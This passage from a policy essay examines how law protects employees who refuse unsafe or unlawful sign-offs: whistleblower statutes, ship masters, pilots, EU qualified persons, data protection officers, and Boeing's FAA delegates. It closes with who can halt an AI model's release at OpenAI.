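Suppose a manager at a nuclear plant tells an inspector to record a weld inspection she has not done. On 1 March she refuses by email, explaining that a false record would break the commission's rules. On 12 April the plant tells her that it is cutting four of the 40 jobs in her department, including hers.

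She has 180 days from that notice, until 9 October, to complain to the Labor Department. The 180 days usually start when the employer tells her its decision, not on her last day at work. To get an investigation, she has to show that she made a protected refusal, that the plant knew about it and then acted against her, and that the circumstances suggest a link. The email proves the refusal and the plant's knowledge of it, and a gap of six weeks is normally enough to suggest a link.

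At a hearing, she must persuade the judge that her email was probably one reason the plant chose her, even if the job cuts themselves were genuine. Suppose the plant ranked her 18th out of 40 staff in February, then 38th when it ranked them again in late March. If the plant can't explain the change, she will probably meet this test.

The plant can still win by showing that it would have chosen her anyway. If she was already 38th in February, it probably will win. If the evidence is mixed and the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plant would have cut her job anyway, the inspector wins under section 211, because 60 per cent falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. She would lose on the same facts under the test that California applies to company lawyers, because she would have to show that she would probably have kept her job if not for the email.

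### How often employees win

Employees rarely win these cases, even though the burden of proof favours them. In a 2007 study of the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, the law professor Richard Moberly found that the Labor Department's investigators ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6 per cent) and its judges in 6 of 93 (6.5 per cent). Later figures for all the whistleblower laws the department enforces show that investigators typically uphold only one or two complaints in a hundred.

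These figures somewhat overstate how often employees fail. Many more complaints, often about a fifth, end in a settlement, and some settlements pay well. Filing costs nothing, so weak complaints are common. But Moberly also found that investigators and judges rejected many claims on narrow legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer outside the law's scope, and that investigators seemed to misapply the burden of proof. A statute whose rules favour employees can still achieve little if most cases end before those rules are applied.

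The process is also slow. Investigators are supposed to finish nuclear cases in 30 days and Sarbanes-Oxley cases in 60. The department's inspector general found that by early 2020 the average whistleblower investigation took about nine months. A hearing and appeals come after that.

### What a lawsuit leaves undone

None of these remedies stops the decision the employee objected to. The FDA kept Gambro's dialysers off the market because Balla reported them, and he did not sue until six months later.

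They also do not usually protect a refusal based on risk alone. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she thought doing so would endanger patients lost her case in 1978, for much the same reason as Pierce. Nuclear workers are better protected because their industry has so many safety rules that a serious worry is nearly always also a suspected violation. The statute that protects them would do far less for workers in an occupation with few detailed rules, such as testing AI models.

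Under the federal statutes, a court can order an employer to take an employee back, but the order is hard to enforce. David Welch, the chief financial officer of a small Virginia bank company, refused to certify its accounts in 2002 because he thought they overstated its income. The company fired him that autumn. In 2004 he became the first person to win a Sarbanes-Oxley case before a Labor Department judge, who ordered the company to reinstate him. It refused, and a federal court would not enforce the order while the company appealed. In 2007 the department's review board reversed the decision, holding that Welch could not reasonably have believed that the accounts misled investors. A federal appeals court agreed in August 2008, nearly six years after he was fired.

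## Protecting a post when there is no profession

Engineers, doctors and lawyers owe their duties because they hold a licence. Many jobs that matter to public safety have no licensing board, or draw people from several professions. A legislature can then attach the duty to the job itself by creating a protected post. The law sets the post's powers and independence, whatever the holder's profession.

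Some people in protected posts also hold licences. Two airline pilots in one cockpit may hold the same type of licence, but only one commands the flight, and her special authority ends when she hands the aircraft to the next crew.

### Commanding a ship

Before radio, a ship's master was out of the owner's reach for weeks and had to decide alone. Today an owner can telephone the bridge at any hour and ask why the ship has slowed down. In 1994 the ferry Estonia sank in a Baltic storm and 852 people died. The next year, governments added a rule to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, to protect decisions that the master thought necessary for safe navigation. The UK brought the rule into law through *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997).

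The current version, regulation 34-1 of SOLAS chapter V, is broader. As shipinspection.eu quotes it, the owner, the charterer (a customer who hires the whole ship) and anyone else "shall not prevent or restrict the master" from taking a decision that she considers necessary, in her "professional judgement", to keep people at sea safe and protect the marine environment. A master who shelters from a storm therefore doesn't have to prove that the storm would have sunk her ship.

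On everything else, a ship's master works for the owner. One ferry company's *Job Description Master* (2025) calls her the "ultimate authority on board" but also the owner's direct representative, who must protect the owner's interests. Those roles conflict when caution costs money. In *The Hill Harmony* (2000), a case before the UK's House of Lords, the charterer had told a ship to cross the Pacific by the short northern route, but the master twice took a longer southern one because he had met bad weather in the north on an earlier voyage. The Lords held that the choice of route was a commercial matter for the charterer unless safety justified a refusal, and that in this case it did not. The owner therefore had to bear the cost of the lost time, and masters know that owners remember such losses.

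Pressure over schedules can also bypass the master. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The public inquiry found a memo in which the company's operations manager at the port demanded departures 15 minutes early and told his assistants to press the ship's first officer if he was too slow. The first officer, who was responsible for seeing that the doors were closed, left for his post on the bridge before anyone had closed them. The master assumed that all was well and sailed. Managers had earlier rejected masters' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Regulation 34-1 did not exist then, but it would have done little to help, because it protects a master's decision to wait and this master didn't know the doors were open.

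The regulation also does not mention dismissal. A threat to fire a master if she refuses to sail would arguably "restrict" her, but the regulation is much harder to apply to an owner who simply hires someone else for the next voyage.

### Commanding an aircraft

The American rule for pilots, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares her position to that of captains in the days of sail.

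Airline captains have a more detailed version. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives them "full control and authority" over the aircraft and crew during flight. Before departure, a captain shares responsibility with a dispatcher, an airline employee who plans and follows flights from the ground. Both must sign a release, and each may sign only if they believe the flight can be made safely. Either can therefore stop a flight that their employer wants to leave.

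Lay, the helicopter pilot who refused to fly in bad weather, was fired despite having final authority over the flight. Since 2000 a federal statute has protected airline employees from retaliation over safety complaints, but neither that statute nor section 91.3 prevents an airline from offering the flight to another crew. The second captain must also refuse if the visibility is below the legal minimum for landing, but may be happy to go if the first captain was only uneasy about the forecast.

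### Certifying a batch of medicine

Nobody in the EU can lawfully sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. EU law has required this since 1975, and the current rules are in articles 48 to 52 of *Directive 2001/83/EC*. A company cannot get a manufacturing authorisation without a qualified person, and must have one "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. She normally needs a relevant university degree and two years' experience of testing medicines, though a longer degree reduces the experience required. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* adds that the national medicines authority must register or approve her.

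Suppose a factory makes 200,000 tablets. The production staff record each step, and the laboratory tests samples. The qualified person compares these records with the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation, which sets out how the company must make the drug and what each tablet may contain. If everything matches, she certifies the batch in a register, which the company must keep for inspectors for at least five years. If the tablets dissolve too slowly, she doesn't certify them, and the company can't ship them even if the sales manager objects.

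The written standards leave her some judgement. The European Commission's certification guidance, *Annex 16* (2015), lets her consider passing a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the finished product meets its specifications and the company has investigated what went wrong. Importers of medicine from outside the EU must normally repeat the main tests within the EU, unless it has an agreement with the exporting country.

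The directive does very little to make the qualified person independent. Articles 48 to 52 don't forbid her employer from instructing or firing her. Article 48 even lets the owner of the company act as its qualified person if he has the qualifications, in which case the person who can veto a sale also profits from it. The directive relies instead on making her certificate compulsory and exposing her to punishment. Member states must enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend her once they open proceedings against her.

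Firing her also gains the company little. It needs another qualified person at once to keep selling, and her replacement will have to compare the same laboratory result with the same limit.

This system's weakness is that a certificate can't be better than the standard behind it. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, because the active ingredient from a Chinese factory contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer. The factory had changed its process in 2012, and routine tests did not look for NDMA, so for about six years qualified persons could do their job correctly and still release contaminated tablets.

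### Advising on personal data

A data protection officer has nearly the opposite position. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies to appoint one, along with organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records. More than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2023, according to research quoted in the *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

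Under article 38(3), the officer must not "receive any instructions" about how to do her tasks, the organisation may not dismiss or penalise her for performing them, and she reports directly to its highest level of management. Her tasks, listed in article 39, are to advise, to monitor whether the organisation obeys the law, and to deal with the regulator. Suppose a supermarket chain plans to track shoppers through their phones, and she tells the directors that this would be illegal. They may not order her to change her opinion, but she has no veto, so they can ignore it and start tracking. The article doesn't oblige her to report them, although she can consult the regulator, which has the power to stop the tracking.

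Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explain how far the protection from dismissal goes. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a German company had appointed its head of legal affairs, LH, as data protection officer in February 2018. That July it gave her notice because it was outsourcing both jobs. German courts held the dismissal invalid. When a company is legally required to have a data protection officer, German law allows it to dismiss that officer only for "just cause", meaning facts serious enough to end the contract without notice, and the courts held that a reorganisation was not serious enough. The company argued that German law went further than the GDPR allowed.

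The CJEU disagreed. The GDPR forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, and does not govern the rest of her employment. Countries may protect her more strongly, as long as the company can still remove an officer who is no longer competent or doesn't do the job. In a country without a rule like Germany's, LH would have had to show that the company was really punishing her for her work.

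The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) shows that the demand for independence can also lead to a data protection officer's removal. FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at a German company that also made him its data protection officer in 2015. The state's privacy regulator asked for his removal, and the company dismissed him from the post in December 2017, arguing that the two roles conflicted. The CJEU held that officers have a conflict of interests if their other duties lead them to determine "the objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. National courts must judge this case by case, and a country's protection against dismissal must not keep an officer with such a conflict in the post. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled against FC in June 2023, finding that the two roles are usually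 incompatible.

A company could misuse the X-FAB rule by giving an officer it finds inconvenient a conflicting duty and then removing her for the conflict. She would have a good reply, because article 38(6) makes the company responsible for preventing the conflict, so a court could expect it to withdraw the extra duty before removing her. But she would have to make that argument in court after losing the post.

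The sanction for wrongful dismissal also varies by country. In Germany the dismissal is void and the officer keeps her job. Belgian law does not specify compensation for officers, and Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* reports that in May 2024 the Brussels Labour Court set it at three months' pay. A large company could easily decide that paying this was worthwhile to get an officer who raised fewer objections.

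### How independent data protection officers are

The best evidence comes from the EDPB's survey, in which 25 regulators investigated officers' working conditions during 2023 and received 17,490 completed questionnaires. In the median country, 14 per cent of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do her tasks, which the GDPR forbids. The figure was above 20 per cent in eight countries.

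Reports that data protection officers had been punished were rare, at no more than 4.35 per cent in any country. Officers much more often lacked time, money or access. In the median country, only 46 per cent of officers worked full time, and only 47 per cent of those with a budget controlled it. One regulator thought that an officer might avoid criticising an organisation that could cut her budget. On average, about 17 per cent of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management at all. In the median country, only 23 per cent said that the organisation consulted her on every data protection issue.

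These answers probably make the officers look more independent than they are. Organisations completed 15,108 of the questionnaires and officers only 2,382, and both were answering regulators who can impose fines. Among officers, 47 per cent said that the organisation followed their opinions very well, compared with 61 per cent among organisations. Some of that gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators questioned only one of the two groups. The survey also can't show whether the officers' advice was good, or what would have happened without them.

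The case of Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms company, shows that a data protection officer can keep the post but have almost no influence. In March 2025 Norway's regulator fined the company 4 million kroner (about €350,000) for not properly assessing whether its officer was independent and not giving the officer a direct line to top management, according to Arnold & Porter's *Norwegian Decision Sends Message to Companies* (2025). Pearl Cohen's *Norway's privacy regulator issues fine for organizational GDPR breaches* adds that the officer had no access to senior management for over a year, and that the investigation began with anonymous tips. The officer had a legal right to be heard, but enforcing it depended on somebody else complaining.

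MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that Telenor ended its data protection officer arrangement after the regulator notified it of the case. The GDPR protects the officer from dismissal for doing her job, but it doesn't require every organisation to appoint one. A law that creates a protected post therefore needs to specify which companies must keep it filled.

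### The four posts compared

| | Ship's master | Pilot in command | Qualified person | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does she serve? | People at sea and the marine environment on safety; otherwise the owner | Everyone the flight could hurt, as well as the airline | Patients | People whose data the organisation holds |
| Can the employer go ahead without her? | Not while she commands the ship | Not on her flight, but another crew may take it | No, unless another qualified person certifies the batch | Yes |
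| Can the employer replace her? | Yes; the SOLAS rule does not mention dismissal | Yes, subject to retaliation law | Yes, with someone the authority accepts | Not for doing her job; in Germany, usually only for just cause |
| Who enforces the duty? | The country where the ship is registered | The Federal Aviation Administration | National medicines authorities, which can inspect the register | Privacy regulators, and courts if she is dismissed |

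The qualified person has almost no job protection, but her veto probably makes her harder to ignore than the data protection officer, who has strong job protection and no veto. A company can't sell its products without her approval, so it has to give her the records she needs, whereas Telenor could leave its officer out for a year and keep trading.

### Why the veto over medicines has lasted

The qualified person's veto has lasted half a century and survived a complete rewrite of EU medicines law. The new directive keeps the post. It takes effect on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The conditions for becoming a qualified person move to an annex, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* tells manufacturers not to expect "a real relief" from the change.

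Part of the explanation is that a batch is a discrete, numbered thing that can be locked in a warehouse until someone decides whether to release it. An organisation's use of personal data usually has no equivalent moment for a decision. The supermarket might begin by counting phones, later link them to loyalty cards, and a year later sell the results to advertisers. A veto would need a rule about which of these changes had to wait for the officer's approval.

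Frequent decisions make refusal ordinary. A factory may release hundreds of batches a year, so rejecting one costs a small part of its revenue, and managers can plan for it. The qualified person gets regular practice at refusing, and inspectors can see from a long record if she never does. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, had to object to a single, closely watched launch while the whole programme waited for an answer.

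The written standard protects both the qualified person and the company. She doesn't have to convince a manager that patients will be hurt, only that the tablets are outside the limit. The company knows that she can't hold back a batch because she dislikes the price or doubts that the drug works. Data protection law has fewer limits of that kind. It often requires weighing an organisation's interests against a person's privacy, and two competent officers can disagree about the result. An officer who could veto the organisation's decision would also be helping to decide how it uses data, which comes close to the conflict of interests in X-FAB.

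Ship masters and aircraft pilots have kept their authority without a complete written standard. Their decisions are discrete and frequent, but they also physically control the vessel or aircraft and usually share the danger. Someone elsewhere can't easily overrule the person at the controls. Office jobs lack this protection because a manager can often carry out the disputed action himself.

The veto has lasted a long time, which shows that companies can work with it but not that it makes medicines safer. The United States has no qualified person. Its rules require each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject products, so a department holds the veto instead of one named person. A fair test would compare defects under the two systems while allowing for their other differences.

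Where no written standard exists, a legislature can still make an adviser harder to ignore by requiring the organisation to record why it rejected her advice. EU guidelines recommend this as good practice for data protection officers, but in the EDPB's survey only 35 per cent of respondents in the median country said they always did it. If the law required a written reason, signed by a director and open to the regulator, the supermarket could still track phones, but the regulator would have a document to ask for and the director would have a reason to hesitate before signing.

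## Finding and punishing pressure on employees who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, lets some Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays their salaries and wants its aircraft delivered on time, so its managers have a reason to press them to give approval. Congress has banned such pressure, but the FAA can punish it only if somebody discovers it.

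### Acting for the FAA on Boeing's payroll

Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA grants certification authority to a company, and the employees who use it form the company's ODA unit. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. Some unit members are engineers who approve parts of a design or witness tests. Others inspect finished aircraft and, when the FAA allows it, issue airworthiness certificates. Each certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate, and an airline can't lawfully fly the aircraft without it.

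Boeing chooses the members of its unit, following a procedures manual that the FAA approves. Under a 2020 law, the FAA must also approve each new member at a company that designs aircraft. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, by a panel that Congress ordered, a member answers to Boeing managers, but while she does delegated work she is "legally distinct from" the company and must act independently of it. FAA rules also require Boeing to give her enough authority and to protect her from interference and conflicting duties.

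Suppose an inspector finds that a new 787 has fasteners that the approved design does not allow. She must withhold her signature until Boeing replaces them or shows that she is wrong, and her manager can't lawfully order her to sign. He could ask another unit member to sign, but that person would have to check the aircraft against the same design. He could also take the dispute to the FAA. FAA staff told the panel of instances in which FAA managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. Her refusal therefore binds Boeing but not the FAA, whereas a building official can't supply a licensed engineer's missing seal.

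### The ban that followed the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. One of its provisions became section 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, titled *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

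The section makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a company that builds airliners to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally for each violation, and it keeps its other powers against the company. Interference can mean "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. It can also mean other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA.

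This definition leaves out a good deal of the pressure managers can apply. A supervisor who tells an inspector that she will regret holding up a delivery has clearly broken the law. A supervisor who stops by every hour to mention that the customer's crew is waiting probably hasn't, though the effect may be much the same. A colleague who isn't a supervisor can pressure her without violating this section. The definition also doesn't mention pay or promotion, which a manager can use against her months later without having made a threat. She might then have a claim under the whistleblower statute for airline employees, which the same 2020 law extended to aircraft manufacturers.

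A unit member must promptly report interference to an office that Boeing designates. That office investigates and sends the FAA her report, its findings, any action it took and any "potentially mitigating factors". Boeing can't lawfully keep the complaint to itself, which is an improvement on an ordinary internal hotline. But Boeing still hears about the problem before the FAA does, and it writes the findings that the FAA receives.

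The ban would probably not have prevented the crashes, because protection from pressure only helps employees act on what they already know. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change to the aircraft, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash.

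### From the 2020 fines to the 2022 renewal

In August 2020, before Congress passed the ban, the FAA proposed two fines over pressure at Boeing's South Carolina plant. The larger, about $1.07 million, was mainly over reporting lines. The FAA (2020) alleged that, from November 2017 to July 2019, some members of two ODA units answered to bosses without approved ODA positions, and that managers outside the unit put undue pressure on members from September 2018 to May 2019. The smaller fine, $184,522, was over a single inspection of a 787-9 on 26 February 2020, when Boeing allegedly failed to follow its quality procedures and pressured or interfered with the unit members involved.

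Boeing settled both cases in February 2021 for $1,217,854. After reviewing the evidence again, the FAA dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a unit manager for reporting pressure. It reduced the penalty by $33,333, which suggests that it would have charged little for retaliation. Boeing gave up its right to appeal and agreed that the alleged violations would count as a violation history, which can justify a heavier sanction for a later offence. Both sides also agreed that preventing interference was essential to Boeing's "qualifications to continue to hold that delegation of authority".

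The FAA announced the settlement as part of a $6.6 million total, which is more than Boeing paid over interference. The other $5.4 million was for missing targets in a 2015 agreement about regulatory compliance (FAA, 2021).

A day before that announcement, the DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the Transportation Department and its agencies, reported that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure its staff were adequately independent. Gates writes that the auditors described documented cases in which Boeing managers had pushed for a quick finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". The auditors also recommended examining the conflict that arises when an engineer finalises design details for Boeing and then assesses compliance for the FAA. That engineer is under pressure even if nobody threatens her, because rejecting the design means rejecting her own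 work.

The problem continued after the settlement. In December 2021, a Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers said that the FAA's Boeing office was investigating undue pressure in the programme. In May 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five, saying it wanted to review improvements on several matters, including interference and independence.

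### How common the pressure is

In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee examined in its investigation of the 737 MAX, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those percentages may not hold for the whole unit, because some employees may have been cautious in answering their own employer and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, the figures make it unlikely that pressure was confined to a few managers in South Carolina.

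The expert panel, which reported in February 2024, drew on a broader range of evidence but gave no comparable percentages. Its members interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. Its findings are therefore more useful for describing the pressure than for estimating how often it occurs.

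In 2021, Boeing moved management of the ODA unit away from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still punish members, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some members who had raised concerns reported that their managers later treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". A member's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.

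Boeing could not show a review panel whether its reforms worked. The panel asked for measurements, received none, and concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The panel also found that the rules against interference made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and that some people saw a heated technical argument as interference. An engineer who is wrong about a test result needs a colleague to tell her so. A ban on every attempt to change her mind would make her decisions worse, which is a fair reason for Congress to have limited the ban to blatant behaviour.

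Formal reports are much rarer than the 2016 survey would suggest. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) referred to 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA, a figure Senator Maria Cantwell cited in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Even if each allegation came from a different person, that is at most about one in 30 of the unit's 1,000 or more members. The comparison is crude because perceiving potential pressure differs from making an allegation, and the reforms may have reduced the problem since 2016. But fear of the consequences would also produce this gap, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much pressure there is.

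### The 2025 fine and what followed

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Investigators found that four key bolts were missing. On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had identified hundreds of quality system violations at Boeing's factory in Renton and a supplier's factory in Wichita, and Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification.

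The fines also covered interference. A Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This was at least nearly three years after Congress passed the ban. In response, Boeing pointed to the safety and quality plan it had introduced in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025).

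Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public learned of this only in September, from *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (Shepardson, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had earlier dismissed such fines as "the cost of doing business".

Meanwhile, Boeing was regaining the power to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA had withdrawn it for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years. On 26 September, two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue some certificates, alternating weekly with FAA staff. In July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue all of them.

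The FAA (2026) based the July decision on eight months in which its staff and Boeing's had produced comparable findings about production quality. Alternating weeks was a good test because Boeing's certifiers should have found fewer problems than the FAA if they had been approving aircraft without proper checks. But both sides knew that the FAA was comparing them, so managers had a strong reason not to pressure the certifiers during the trial. The result is weaker evidence of what will happen now that the trial is over.

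### Employees who held firm

In both 2020 cases, the FAA found that unit members had made sure, despite the alleged pressure, that the aircraft conformed and were safe before anyone issued certificates. In the 2023–24 case, the member judged the aircraft non-compliant and faced pressure to sign anyway. The FAA did not state in its announcement whether the member eventually signed.

These cases show that some employees can resist their employer when the law gives them a clear standard and the power to withhold a signature, but not how many do. A member who refuses has a reason to report the pressure and will usually have a record of the defect. A member who gives in has signed a false finding, and she would have to admit that to report her manager. The FAA will therefore tend to hear about the pressure that failed, and the number of refusals on file can't be used to estimate how many members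 gave in.

Pressure would be easier to judge if the FAA could see what happened after each refusal. Boeing could be required to log every aircraft that a unit member declined to approve, why, what the company repaired and who eventually signed. FAA inspectors could then re-examine a random sample of aircraft, including some that nobody had objected to. That would also catch managers who reassign an inspection to a member more likely to approve the aircraft.

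### Whether the fines exceed the gain

An employer that cared only about money would press an employee to sign when the gain exceeded the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A $1 million fine with a 5 per cent chance of detection has an expected penalty of $50,000.

The FAA has never published a fine that covered only one act of pressure on a Boeing employee. The $184,522 fine for the 787-9 inspection, part of the 2021 settlement, comes closest, but it also covered quality control failures. The rest of that settlement covered both pressure and faulty reporting lines. In its 2025 announcement, the FAA did not specify how much of the $3,139,319 was for interference.

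The gain from avoiding a delay also has to be estimated. If $30 million of an airliner's price is due on delivery and financing costs Boeing 8 per cent a year, a one-day delay costs about $6,600 in interest, a week costs about $46,000 and 30 days cost about $197,000. The table compares these gains with three possible fines.

| Fine | Expected penalty if the FAA detects one case in ten | Detection rate needed to cancel a week's gain | Detection rate needed to cancel 30 days' gain |
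|---|---|---|---|
| $184,522 (the 787-9 case) | $18,452 | 25% | Impossible, as the gain exceeds the fine |
| $1,217,854 (whole 2021 settlement) | $121,785 | 3.8% | 16% |
| $3,139,319 (whole 2025 total) | $313,932 | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The fine is too small to deter pressure, judging by the figure closest to a single incident. If one case in ten is detected, the expected penalty is less than three days' interest. The 2025 total would look like a much better deterrent if it were all for one act of pressure, but it also covered hundreds of quality violations and two unairworthy aircraft. Blumenthal's complaint is therefore probably right about interference, though the FAA would have to publish a breakdown of the total to settle the question.

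The sum leaves out other savings and losses. Pressing for a signature might also save Boeing the price of a repair or compensation to a customer. But a crash would cost it far more than any fine, and the FAA can withdraw its authority to certify. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes regaining the regulator's trust as crucial to raising production and deliveries. If losing the authority delayed a month's output of 38 aircraft by a week each, the interest alone would come to about $1.7 million, more than nine times the fine for the 787-9 inspection. But the FAA withdrew the authority over the crashes and production quality, and began to restore it just after accusing Boeing of interference, so a manager has had little reason to think that pressing an inspector would lose the company that authority.

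Managers also have different incentives from the company. Boeing pays the fine, while the manager who gets the aircraft out on time may earn a bonus. Section 44742 tries to fix this by letting the FAA fine supervisors personally, which is its best idea. But the penalties announced in 2020, 2021 and 2025 were all against Boeing, and the conduct in the first two cases predated the ban on such pressure.

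The FAA said that the 2025 fines used its maximum statutory authority, so larger fines would require Congress to raise the limit. The FAA could also try to detect more cases. In the formula, doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the fine, and detecting more cases may also let somebody find a defective aircraft before it flies.

### Whether the FAA could do the work itself

The simplest way to stop Boeing from pressuring the people who certify its aircraft would be for the FAA to employ them. The usual objection is that the FAA has neither the staff nor the expertise. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA. That is about 60 Boeing employees for each engineer or project manager.

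The staffing argument is partly about money. If each government engineer hired to replace a delegate cost $200,000 a year, 1,500 of them would cost $300 million, which Congress could charge to manufacturers. Expertise is harder to replace, because the people who best understand a new flight control system are usually those who built it. The panel also heard that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing and the FAA. A large new workforce might spend years learning what the delegates already know.

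Direct control by the FAA has a mixed record too. When Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft, the FAA was issuing the airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX, and its staff certified that aircraft with the bolts missing. An inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see behind a finished cabin wall. The FAA argues that letting Boeing issue certificates again frees FAA inspectors to watch the critical stages of assembly, where they are more likely to catch such a mistake. The argument is good for final inspections but weaker for deciding whether a new design is safe, where the FAA missed the importance of MCAS after relying on Boeing to identify it.

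Government employees can also feel schedule pressure. The inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's own oversight office worked in a culture driven by the demand to meet certification schedules, and FAA managers sometimes overruled unit members in Boeing's favour. Moving every certifier to the FAA would end Boeing's control over their pay, but the industry could still pressure their managers.

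The FAA's shortage of staff is a good reason to let Boeing's engineers do much of the certification work, but not to let Boeing decide their raises, rank them for furloughs or investigate their complaints first. The FAA could approve pay cuts, transfers and dismissals for unit members, and receive their complaints directly, with far fewer people than it would need to inspect every aircraft. Boeing would still benefit from delegation, but its managers would have fewer ways to punish an inspector who refused to sign.

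## What AI safety staff can and cannot do today

Boeing's certifiers can hold up an aircraft because an airline may not fly it without their certificate. Neither American nor EU law requires an employee's signature before a company releases an AI model. AI safety staff have to rely on their employers' own rules and on laws that protect some of them if they report a danger.

### Who can stop a release

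At OpenAI, the power to stop a release on safety grounds belongs to the directors on its Safety and Security Committee. A nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission) that runs the business. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to reorganise this way in return for commitments, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 of them.

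WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* sets out the Delaware terms, which keep the committee in the nonprofit. The committee can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

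The chief executive can fire a tester but not a committee member. Only the nonprofit can appoint or remove the company's directors, according to the State AG Report. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Every other director can still sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's independence from the company it controls may depend on two people.

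These terms are harder for OpenAI to abandon than a company policy. Rob Bonta signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on behalf of the people of California, so someone outside OpenAI can hold the company to it. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's testers have no such power. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The directors can reverse the leaders' decisions, but only if they learn of the problem in time. A tester who disagrees with her managers has to persuade people several levels above her, like the company lawyer with the heater records.

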